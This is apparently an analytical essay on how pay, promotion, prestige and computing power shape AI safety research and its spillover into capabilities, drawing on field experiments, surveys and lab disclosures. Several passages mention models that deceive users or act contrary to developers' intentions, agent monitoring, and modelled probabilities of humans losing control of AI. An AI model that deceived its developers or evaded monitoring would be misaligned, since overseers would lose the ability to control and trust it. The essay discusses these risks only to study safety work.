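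*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that measured performance, although it varied career prospects rather than pay. The researchers worked with the government when it created a new job for rural health workers in 2010. Recruitment posters promised a route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer in half of 48 districts and stressed service to the community in the other half. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so later differences between the two groups came from who had applied and who had been chosen.

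The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results who were, on average, somewhat less devoted to their communities, though the difference in devotion could be due to chance. There was no such difference among the best-qualified applicants. Hiring panels weighted ability heavily, so the people they chose in the districts with career posters were more able and just as public-spirited. These workers made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served.

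Ashraf and colleagues explain this by what applicants give up to take the job. Very able people usually have better-paid alternatives, so they apply for a modest public job only if they care about the work. Better career prospects attract some able people who care a lot but could not previously justify the sacrifice, along with less able people who mainly want the prospects. An employer who picks the most able applicants hires the first group, while one who picks at random hires some of both.

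The economist Erika Deserranno's result in Uganda was less encouraging. According to Ashraf and colleagues, she found in 2019 that the expectation of higher earnings discouraged public-spirited people from applying for a charity job that combined health promotion with selling. Workers who then earned less than they expected were 14 percentage points more likely than others to drop out within two years. The result may differ from those in Mexico and Zambia because high expected earnings made the job look like sales work. A safety job at a company that sells AI might give applicants the same impression.

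The Zambian explanation shows a weakness in the $250,000 threshold. Suppose one researcher could earn $1.3 million a year at a frontier company and asks for $400,000 to work on safety. Another has no other offer above $90,000 and accepts a safety job at $100,000. The threshold would exclude the first, who would give up $900,000 a year, and admit the second, who would gain at least $10,000. A better test of motive is how much less a person accepts than they could earn elsewhere.

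Weak decoupling also has a drawback. If a safety employer matched frontier pay, nobody would have to give up money to join, so the employer could no longer infer anything about applicants' motives from their willingness to join. If it paid half of frontier pay, it could still learn something about their motives, and researchers could still afford to move. It would lose the indifferent researchers, which matters if the aim is to draw talent away from capability work but matters little if the aim is good safety research.

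The field experiments don't refute the critics' main point, though. Exam results helped the Zambian panels choose well, and household visits and children's weight showed whether the panels had succeeded. Safety research often lacks a comparable test. Where managers can't check the work, they have to trust researchers to do the right thing, and the 40% and 16% figures in the Swiss experiment suggest that character makes a large difference in that situation. It makes sense to pay generously for engineering that someone can check, and to look harder at motives when hiring people to decide what a safety programme should study.

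People in the same debates also worry about the employer. A laboratory with a large payroll needs a steady income, and AI product sales may be a more reliable source than a few donors. Its leaders could then gradually shift towards capabilities work, even if every researcher had joined for the right reasons. The experiments can't settle this, because two of the employers were governments and the third was a charity.

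### What AI researchers said they wanted

Shortly before the boom, AI researchers cared about several things more than salary. For *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed 254 recent graduates of leading American doctoral programmes in AI between November 2019 and January 2020. Between 64% and 70% called each of four things extremely important in a job: room to grow, good colleagues and culture, interesting technical problems, and freedom to pursue their own research. Only about half said the same of salary, and about half of social impact.

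Graduates' reasons for choosing their first job after the doctorate differed by citizenship. Among US citizens, 41% counted salary among their main considerations and 42% counted social impact. Among foreign graduates working in the United States, 61% mentioned salary and 44% mentioned immigration. Some of them can't work for a safety organisation that is unable to sponsor a visa, however well it pays.

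These answers come from a different labour market, before anyone was offering researchers $100 million. Respondents ranked access to computing power and data among the least important features of a job, which many researchers would be unlikely to do now. Only 11% of the people contacted responded. People may also understate how much they care about money, because it is unflattering to admit.

Still, the graduates' order of priorities helps explain why nonprofits and government struggled to attract them. Only 34% were likely to consider a job at a nonprofit and 31% a job in government, compared with 75% for academia and 68% for a large company. They thought nonprofits offered good colleagues and the most social impact but poor pay. They rated government worst for growth, colleagues and research freedom, so higher salaries alone would not have made it attractive. Fewer than one in five had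 ever heard from a recruiter for a government or nonprofit job, while most had heard from companies or universities. Aiken and colleagues could not tell whether more recruiting would have changed the graduates' minds, but trying it would have cost far less than matching a company's salary.

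## How promotion and prestige are awarded

Before the boom, AI graduates put room to grow ahead of salary in describing the job they wanted. For most people growth means promotion, and managers need evidence to promote someone. A researcher who makes training 5% cheaper can show a manager that figure. A researcher who spends the year looking for signs that a model deceives its users may find none, and the manager can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the search was poor.

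### Rewarding what is easy to measure

When one task is easier to measure than another, rewarding results pulls effort away from the one that is harder to measure. Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) set out the standard theory, with schoolteachers as its main example. Bonuses for test scores encourage teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which tests measure poorly. In 1989 one teacher in South Carolina even gave students the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

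The theory assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't mind which tasks they do. Suppose a researcher is content to do 10 units of work a year, and that doing more is as bad for them as losing (total − 10)² / 2 in pay. On a flat salary, the researcher does 10 units and splits them as the manager asks, say five on capabilities and five on safety.

Now the company adds a bonus of 2 for each unit of capability output. It pays nothing extra for safety output because it can't measure that output. The researcher can earn 2 more, with no extra effort, for each unit of work shifted from safety to capabilities, so they stop doing safety work. They also work more in total, until the burden of a little more work equals the bonus for it. That burden is total − 10 per unit, which reaches 2 at 12 units, so the researcher does 12 units of capability work and no safety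 work.

A smaller bonus would do almost as much damage. With a bonus of 0.2 per unit, the researcher would do only 10.2 units of work, but all of it would still go to capabilities.

With flat pay, the company gets seven fewer units of capability work and keeps five units of safety work. Whether the company is better off depends on how much the safety work is worth. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that flat pay is best when the whole result is worthless without the unmeasured task. If the company could measure both tasks, it could pay 2 per unit for each and get 12 units of work, split however it liked. Because nobody can measure safety, the company gets two fewer units in total with flat pay.

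Real researchers care what they work on. Someone who values a unit of safety work at 3 will ignore a bonus of 2 for a unit of capability work, which is another reason to look at motives when hiring. Safety and capability work can also help each other. If studying how a model works makes both easier, the theory supports a larger bonus for the measurable one.

A bigger difficulty is that the theory is designed to find the best pay rule for the employer and the worker, and leaves out everyone else. A company that places a low value on safety work will knowingly choose to pay bonuses for capability results. A company that pays no bonuses but promotes people for capability results has the same problem, since a promotion is a delayed bonus.

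### How well experts can judge safety research

Flat pay would be unnecessary if experts could reliably recognise good safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by asking ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 proposals for experiments. An AI model wrote the proposals, starting from questions that real proposals at Anthropic might have answered. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

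Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used only the revised scores of raters who felt strongly confident. They then kept only the 92 pairs in which a confident rater had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the rater's choice in 77% of these pairs. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different judgments about whether a technique would work.

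So even when one expert sees a clear winner, others would pick the loser almost a quarter of the time. A promotion panel has the advantage of seeing finished work and can check whether other researchers have used it. The AI-written proposals may also have been more alike than the records of two colleagues. But much safety research is about risks from models that don't exist yet, so a panel can't check whether it was right.

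Larger panels would help most where the choice is already fairly clear. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and judges make mistakes independently. Two judges who agree 77% of the time are then each right about 87% of the time, and a majority of three is right 95% of the time. Judges who agree 53% of the time are each right about 62% of the time, and a majority of three is right 68% of the time. Companies can't yet use AI judges instead, because the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the human choices 60% of the time.

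The multitask problem can also arise within a safety team. Some safety work has results that are easy to measure, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. A company that promotes people for those results will get more of that work and less research on deception, which is harder to measure.

### Ethics staff and the product launch

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people in the early 2020s, most of whom worked or had worked in "responsible AI" at technology companies, on problems such as bias and privacy. The interviewees said that colleagues usually welcomed them in principle, but that companies cared most about launching products on time and judged teams by a few "North Star" metrics, headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users. Engineers' promotions depended on those numbers and deadlines, so an engineer who held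 up a launch to check for harm risked missing a promotion.

One interviewee had heard that if the chief executive adopted a North Star metric for ethics, it "would have just changed everything". Such a metric was hard to find. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them.

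Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months. An ethics worker whose influence depends on personal relationships has to start again with each new boss, who hasn't seen the earlier work.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found much the same in interviews with 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Ethics staff had little authority over products and had to find teams willing to work with them. One group had its own engineers, designers and product managers "but we didn't have a product". Ethics staff made progress by presenting ethics as product quality or as preparation for regulation. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result minimum viable ethics because it leaves out harms that neither reduce product quality nor concern regulators.

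Both studies rely on what staff said and contain no promotion records. Many people declined to speak to Ali and colleagues, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The eight companies in the later study mostly sold software to businesses or ran social media, and neither study shows how frontier companies promote safety researchers now. A safety team at a frontier company may have more power, especially if the company has published a framework under which the team's findings can delay a model. But a finding that delays a model still worsens the metrics by which the company judges its other staff.

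### What a company says it is trying to do

Companies can influence these choices without offering anyone a reward. In *Preventing promotion-focused goals*, Kirshner and Lawson ran four experiments in which more than 400 people in total had to trade an AI system's performance against its fairness or its explainability (how well people can understand its decisions). In psychology, "promotion-focused" goals are about achieving success, not job promotion, and "prevention-focused" goals are about avoiding losses.

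The differences in wording were small. UNSW Business School's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes, for example, a digital marketing firm as either "striving to be a leader and one of the largest firms" in its field or maintaining its position as a well-regarded one. Success-seeking goals made people care less about fairness in the first experiment and about explainability in the second. Kirshner and Lawson conclude that this change in values led people to accept more unethical choices on the firm's behalf, and the third experiment supported that explanation. In the fourth, making such a choice weakened people's values further when the firm was seeking success, which could lead to more unethical choices.

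The participants responded to scenarios, and an unfair marketing system is far less serious than a catastrophe. I expect smaller effects among specialists who have thought about AI risk for years.

But a frontier company that tells its staff they must win a race is setting them a success-seeking goal, and flat pay wouldn't change that. Kirshner and Lawson recommend prevention-focused goals for the units that design and develop AI, which in a frontier company are the capability teams.

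### What a conference paper leads to

Outside the companies, a researcher's standing depends heavily on papers at a few competitive conferences. Companies also use those papers to find people to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) measured how much one acceptance matters, using data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers.

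The study covers about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020. Accepted authors usually write better papers than rejected ones, and they differ in other ways that would affect their careers regardless of acceptance. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in referee scores, demographics and job history. They then compared how the two groups' careers changed after the decision. This comparison assumes that similar authors would have had similar careers if not for the decision. With the adjusted weights, the two groups had been moving to top firms at similar rates before the decision, which supports the assumption.

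Having one paper accepted raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The top firms were Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so the figures exclude moves to OpenAI and Anthropic. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance helped men get jobs at top firms and helped women get tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent university post.

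Five years after researchers moved to top firms, their publication output had fallen by about 57% relative to that of researchers who took tenure-track jobs. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because of these moves. This estimate may be too high if people publish unusually fast just before they move. Those who moved to top firms produced more of the most highly cited AI papers than before, so the loss in quantity overstates the loss in influence.

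A university that rewards conference papers therefore helps large technology companies recruit researchers, who are already drawn away by higher pay. The study doesn't separate safety papers from capability papers. If companies treat them alike, accepting more safety research at conferences would raise its standing but also lead more safety researchers to move to those companies.

### Changing promotion inside a company

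Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easy-to-measure tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A frontier company could do this with separate promotion ladders for capability research and safety research. In the example above, two researchers on flat pay who each split their time evenly together produce 10 units of each kind of work. If both get the capability bonus, they produce 24 units of capability work and no safety work. If one has a capability job with the bonus and the other has a safety job on flat pay, they produce 12 units of capability work and 10 of safety work.

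The company gets more from separate jobs than from flat pay for everyone, but all of the extra work is on capabilities. Separate ladders can give weak decoupling at best, and only if the safety ladder pays enough. The capability researcher earns a bonus of 24, of which 2 compensates for effort, so the safety researcher's base pay has to be 22 higher to make the two jobs equally attractive. The safety ladder also needs senior posts with real authority, or ambitious researchers will have to leave it to advance.

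Some safety work doesn't fit in a separate job, because the person training a model is often the first to see it do something strange. Ali and colleagues' interviewees met product teams that treated ethics as somebody else's problem, and a separate promotion ladder could encourage that attitude. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers can use rules where they can't use rewards. A company could require a safety review early in every project, as several of the interviewees wanted, and refuse to promote anyone who had skipped it.

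Another reform would have a panel decide safety researchers' promotions, instead of managers whose own success depends on launches. The panel could include senior safety researchers from other parts of the company and a few outsiders under confidentiality agreements. It could also keep its own record of each person's work, which would survive a reorganisation. The case for panels rests on what ethics staff said about their managers, and on the finding that discussion and confidence ratings together improve agreement. This evidence doesn't show that panels would choose better people. Safety researchers on a panel may favour their own approach, and researchers will still have a reason to please a chief executive who can overrule the panel.

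Bonuses tied to safety results would need the same judgements, with money riding on each one.

### Changing a hiring norm together

Universities have a simpler problem to fix, because many still judge researchers by counting papers. AI has made paper counts even less informative by making papers easier to produce. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count", and adds that too many computer scientists rely on counting too.

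Fortnow relays a proposal from a group of faculty in theoretical computer science. Hiring committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for example by having them explain the work at a blackboard. The start date makes the change easier to accept, because the long publication lists that people built up under the old rules would still count.

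A department that starts reading three papers per candidate instead of counting publications will hardly change how candidates behave if it acts alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate can write either three careful papers or a dozen quick ones. At a department that reads three papers, careful papers give a 30% chance of an offer and quick ones 10%. At a department that counts publications, the chances are 5% and 20%. Quick papers are then the better choice until about 43% of departments read instead of counting. A joint public statement from many faculty can lead candidates to switch to careful papers sooner, because they start to expect the change before every department has made it.

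Parts of Europe may already have passed that point. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that Britain's national evaluation of universities and the main German and Dutch research funders consider only a limited number of publications. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked candidates for three papers, so a new paper would help only if it was better than the candidate's third-best. Only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for asked for three. Huiberts still considers the practice common enough to build a career on, and has found stable employment while publishing about one paper a year.

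Huiberts also thinks that departments that keep counting papers will lose good candidates and have to hire people who split their work into many small papers. If so, a department gains by changing early, even before the norm shifts. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges mathematics departments not to wait for one another, and to use this year's job advertisements to name the activities they value. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, also encourages departments to change how they review and hire as soon as they can, and to credit contributions to large shared projects. It warns that the changes may mean more work for faculty at first.

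That extra work is an obstacle. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates had to submit a single paper, and Fortnow isn't sure that someone always read it.

AI departments could copy the method with less legal risk than companies that agreed to limit pay, because the departments would be agreeing only on how to judge candidates. A limit of three works would help researchers whose projects take years, including some who work on safety. It wouldn't favour safety over capabilities, since a capability researcher can also choose three excellent papers. To favour safety, departments would have to say which kinds of work they want. They could accept a careful test of somebody else's safety method as one of the three works. They could also accept a confidential report on a dangerous capability that the candidate decided not to publish, since candidates get no credit for that decision when departments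 count papers.

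## Whether safety jobs in frontier companies also advance capabilities

A capability researcher who wants to stop that work could ask to transfer to a safety team at the same company. How well this separates reward from dangerous work depends on what the new job pays and how much it still adds to capabilities.

### Salaries in the job advertisements

OpenAI offers $295,000 to $445,000 a year plus company shares for each of two safety jobs. The *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* would make models safer during pretraining, and the *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* would develop safeguards against misuse and against models that act contrary to their developers' intentions. Anthropic advertises higher maximum pay for capability jobs. It offers $350,000 to $850,000 for a *Research Engineer, Pretraining*. In an older advertisement, it offers $315,000 to $560,000 plus shares for a *Research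 Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* on the team that trains its production models.

These figures come from different companies, so they don't show that capability work pays better. Anthropic may pay more than OpenAI for every kind of research. The ranges also overlap, so a safety researcher at the top of OpenAI's range earns more than a pretraining engineer at the bottom of Anthropic's. But the advertisements show that safety work at a frontier company can pay far more than the $250,000 that people once debated in online forums.

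Even if salary ranges were identical, total pay could differ, because much of it comes in shares and OpenAI's advertisements don't give the size of the share award. A company could pay two researchers $400,000 each in salary, then give the safety researcher $600,000 a year in shares and the capability researcher $1.5 million, and the advertisements wouldn't show the difference.

### How safety work makes models more capable

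The best-known example is learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed in 2017, partly for safety reasons. Writing down exactly what an AI system should do is hard, but people can usually tell which of two attempts is better. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

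People prefer answers that are useful as well as harmless, so the method also made models better products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred a model trained this way to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which used the same method, came out later that year and helped set off the investment boom. If getting the same quality from a much smaller model counts as a capability advance, this was a large one. Someone would probably have found a similar method anyway, because companies needed models that follow instructions.

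OpenAI's pretraining-safety job openly combines safety with capabilities. The team wants to build "safer, more capable base models" (a base model is what comes out of pretraining). Whoever gets the job will select training data, design model architectures and add safety objectives to training. OpenAI looks for people who have already developed or scaled pretraining systems, which is what capability researchers do. If one of them finds a way to filter out dangerous material that also helps the model learn faster, the company will surely use it for both purposes. A job advertisement is partly marketing, and a stated aim doesn't show how much the team adds to capabilities, but a researcher who takes this job to get away from capability work may still be doing it.

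Safety evaluations can guide development too. The same team is supposed to assess risks without waiting for a full-scale training run. If a test on a small model predicts how a large one will behave, the company can avoid spending money on a model it would have to discard. Tests of whether a model can break into computers also show how well it programs, which matters to customers.

Finishing safeguards sooner can bring a model's release forward. OpenAI describes reducing frontier risks as "paramount" to its ability to keep deploying models safely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn $500 million a month and the company won't release it until the safeguards work. A safety team that finishes two months early brings forward $1 billion in revenue, which can help pay for the next model. If the company would have released the model on the same date anyway, the team has made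 the release safer without speeding anything up. Safety staff can therefore speed up a company more when it follows its own safety rules more strictly.

Better ways to monitor AI agents probably also speed up Anthropic's own AI development, because they make it less risky to give agents more research to do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a study in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that help from AI itself explained much of the acceleration.

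Safety research also improves a company's reputation. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 papers as safety and reliability research, out of the generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. This record can reassure customers and attract researchers who would avoid a careless company, and some of those recruits will work on capabilities.

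Companies may also favour safety research that helps their products. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate papers increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. Strauss and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives explain this, because research on a product's harms can hurt sales. But only 6% of university papers dealt with these problems, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation.

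### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common measures of safety were really measures of capability. The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the models, and treated this sum as a model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, while the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

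Next, for each safety test, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on the test and their ranking by capability. This is 100% if the rankings are identical and around zero if they are unrelated. With five models, for example, it is 80% if the first and second swap places and so do the fourth and fifth.

Two of the tests were common measures of alignment with human preferences. On MT-Bench, where an AI model grades conversations, the correlation with capability was 78.7%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, it was 62.1%. The average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%, so these alignment tests correlated with capability about as strongly as capability tests did with one another. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A company could therefore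 train a larger model, get a better alignment score and advertise the score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

These correlations show that more capable models do better on certain safety tests. That would be true even if no safety researcher had ever made a model more capable, so the correlations don't measure how much safety research adds to capabilities. To measure that for a particular method, a company would have to train the same model with and without it, using the same computing power, and compare the capability scores.

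A high correlation doesn't make a safety problem unimportant either. A more capable model causes fewer accidents through incompetence, which is a real benefit, although it may come without dedicated safety work. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. The models they tested are now old, and chat tests reveal little about the AI agents that companies use today.

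If a company bases its safety staff's bonuses on a score that rises with capability, it gives them the same incentive as its capability researchers. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability, so they recommend that designers of new tests report how strongly scores correlate with capability. A company could refuse to base pay or promotion on any test with a high correlation.

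Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that regulators could use to limit computing power for capability research. They think the boundary is too fuzzy to establish whether each project improves capabilities. They would rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss a harmful one, because companies would redescribe their work to escape the limit. The simplest rule that meets their criteria would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt narrow safety work so that companies can spend their remaining computing power on it, but they accept that a rule without this exemption might be easier to enforce.

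### What safety staff can achieve from inside

A safety method can be worth having even if it also makes models more capable, and good methods spread between companies. Learning from human feedback became standard across the industry, and OpenAI's risk-mitigation job includes contributing to best-practice guidelines for other companies. The capability gains spread along with the safety gains, so the world benefits only if the safety gains are larger.

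Some safety research may need the newest models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race to build AI that matches people in every mental ability, but it gives two reasons to use strong models in safety research: results from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. Anthropic (2026) repeats its long-standing position that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and applies the same reasoning to research on AI's effects on security and the economy. Others think that theory and older models are enough for much of the important work, and that new capabilities create dangers such as deception faster than they help prevent them.

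Researchers can sometimes get access to a company's internal information without working there. Staff at METR, a separate nonprofit, analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. But they could do so only because Anthropic invited them, and an employee may see a problem that the company would not choose to show to visitors.

Employees may also influence company decisions. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that, according to Anthropic's listing prospectus, the company has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep up. Safety staff presumably influenced these decisions. The Swiss experiments on immoral work suggest that a company might behave worse if all its worried researchers left, although those who stay often own shares that gain value when it succeeds.

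METR's findings suggest that this influence has limits. On 12 September 2026, during METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, but his own company was speeding up. If the chief executive has not slowed it down, a member of the safety team is unlikely to. Safety staff may still have some effect, since nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without them. Amodei was also asking all the companies to slow down, and a company may want that without being willing to do it alone. Safety staff seem more likely to get an extra test or a delay of a few weeks than a slower research programme.

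### Who gets the computing power

Safety staff also depend on the company for computing power. According to its prospectus, Anthropic divides a single pool of computing power among research, model development, customers and internal use, and demand has historically exceeded supply. Managers who give chips to a safety project therefore take them from other work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how the company divides its AI research compute. Safety work used an estimated 6% in the single week measured, 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and cites a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that called for at least a third of AI research budgets to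 go to safety and ethical use.

Safety researchers' 6% share of Anthropic's research computing is still a large amount. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. If the other 73% all went to research, and the July week was typical, safety researchers used about $390 million worth of computing in six months. The true figure may well be lower, because the 73% includes free users and internal use, but even a tenth of that sum would greatly increase a university group's computing.

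How much computing power each safety researcher gets from the 6% share depends on how much of the research staff works on safety. If safety researchers make up 6% of the staff, they get as much per person as their colleagues, but if they make up 20%, they get about a quarter as much.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the safety team responsible in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it had broken the pledge.

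The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered 20% of the computing power secured by mid-2023 and none of what the company added later. If a company's total computing power doubles every year, 20% of the original amount is only 1.25% of the total after four years. If it doubles every six months, the share falls to 0.08%.

Outsiders also had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping its word. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. A safety researcher with a job offer could then see whether the company really supports its safety teams.

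### A model of the trade-off

Gan, an economist, has modelled what happens when a company moves computing power into safety research. In the model, the company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. With that split, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and the probability that people lose control of AI along the way is 75%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and Gan repeats the main calculations with 25%.

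The risk in any month is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from using a model of a given capability, k is the risk from each further step in capability (not the k in the reward formula), and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress adds months of exposure to h but gives safety knowledge more time to grow.

Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. Halving the share of capability research extends the 18 months by only about four, and doubling the share of safety research from 5% to 10% makes safety knowledge grow about a fifth faster. If the company raises the safety share to 14.8% at its customers' expense, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58% without delaying capabilities. If it concentrates the extra safety research at the beginning, the probability falls to 51%, because early knowledge protects against more of the later risk.

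The company could instead take the computing power from capability research, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow but makes customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's main case, customers are the better source, as long as they can use the computing power freed when capability research ends. Capability research becomes the better source once its share exceeds about 64%, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that the company should take extra computing power for safety from capability research.

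Gan then considers capability spillover. In this version, a unit of computing power spent on safety advances capabilities one-fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research. If the company moves 9.5 percentage points from capability research to safety, capability research slows by 10% without spillover, since √(40.5/50) = 0.9. With spillover it slows by about 8%:

√((40.5 + 0.2 × 14.5) / (50 + 0.2 × 5)) ≈ 0.92

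Gan finds that spillover from safety research into capabilities is a reason to do more safety research. With 50% of computing power in capability research and 14.5% in safety research, spillover raises the probability of catastrophe only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.7%. A regulator who knew about the spillover could lower the probability to about 53% by requiring more safety research. Gan's model limits how much service customers can lose. When safety research also brings better AI models sooner, customers lose less, so the regulator can move more computing power to safety within the same limit.

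A regulator who doesn't know about the spillover misses this opportunity. Gan compares fixed rules, chosen in advance, with the best choice for someone who knows how safety research works. In the ten versions of the model without spillover, a fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than that choice does, but with spillover the difference can exceed eight points.

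The spillover of one-fifth is an assumption, and the result depends on safety research being productive. If it is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the extra computing power reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 98% to 97%. Someone who thinks today's safety research achieves little can therefore accept the model and still object to a safety job that speeds up capabilities.

The model also assumes that the company has no aims of its own and that a regulator can see how the company uses its computers. In practice, managers decide which safety projects get computing power, and they have a commercial reason to choose the ones that also improve the product. A researcher who wants more computing power will learn to propose such projects. The need for computing power can then push safety staff towards capabilities work even if their salaries and promotions don't.

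A limit on capability research would change how researchers get chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, but the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. Such a shift would give ambitious researchers a new reason to join safety teams, whose share of computing power would nearly triple. It would also give managers a new reason to describe capability projects as safety research, which Westover and Sheffield's broad definition is meant to prevent.

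## Pay, computing power and standing outside the frontier companies

A safety researcher at a frontier company depends on the company's computers and may end up helping it advance capabilities. Someone who wants to avoid both needs an equally good job elsewhere. METR, the nonprofit that measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models, probably comes closest to offering one. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, and its staff study whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advertisement from March, lists a salary of $285,548 to $503,116 a year. OpenAI's two safety jobs pay at most $445,000, but OpenAI also gives shares.

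Barnes told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs but still can't find enough talented people to hire, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. METR had 35 staff at the time, and Barnes wanted to make the team many times larger.

### What outside employers offer

Few outside employers pay as much as METR. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists the terms of many research programmes, including two run by MATS, an organisation that trains safety researchers. The MATS residency pays a salary for six to 24 months to people with their own research plan. MATS's better-known programme gives newcomers a stipend and a mentor for 12 weeks. Epoch AI puts pay at around $50,000 for a postdoc, a researcher on a temporary university contract after a doctorate.

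The table compares these jobs with a safety job at OpenAI. The computing figure for OpenAI comes from its *Research acceleration* (2026). It is what customers would have paid for the AI that OpenAI's median researcher used per day in October.

| Job | Pay | Computing power | Unreleased models | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR researcher | $285,548–$503,116 a year, no shares | Free use of AI companies' models | By agreement with each company | No fixed term, but relies on donations |
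| MATS resident | $155,000–$285,000 a year | No preset limit | None listed | 6–24 months |
| MATS 12-week programme | $1,250 a week | $2,000 a week | None listed | 12 weeks, sometimes extended by 6–12 months |
| University postdoc | About $50,000 a year | Depends on grants | Rarely | Temporary |
| OpenAI safety researcher | $295,000–$445,000 a year plus shares | About $2,400 a day for the median researcher | Yes | No fixed term |

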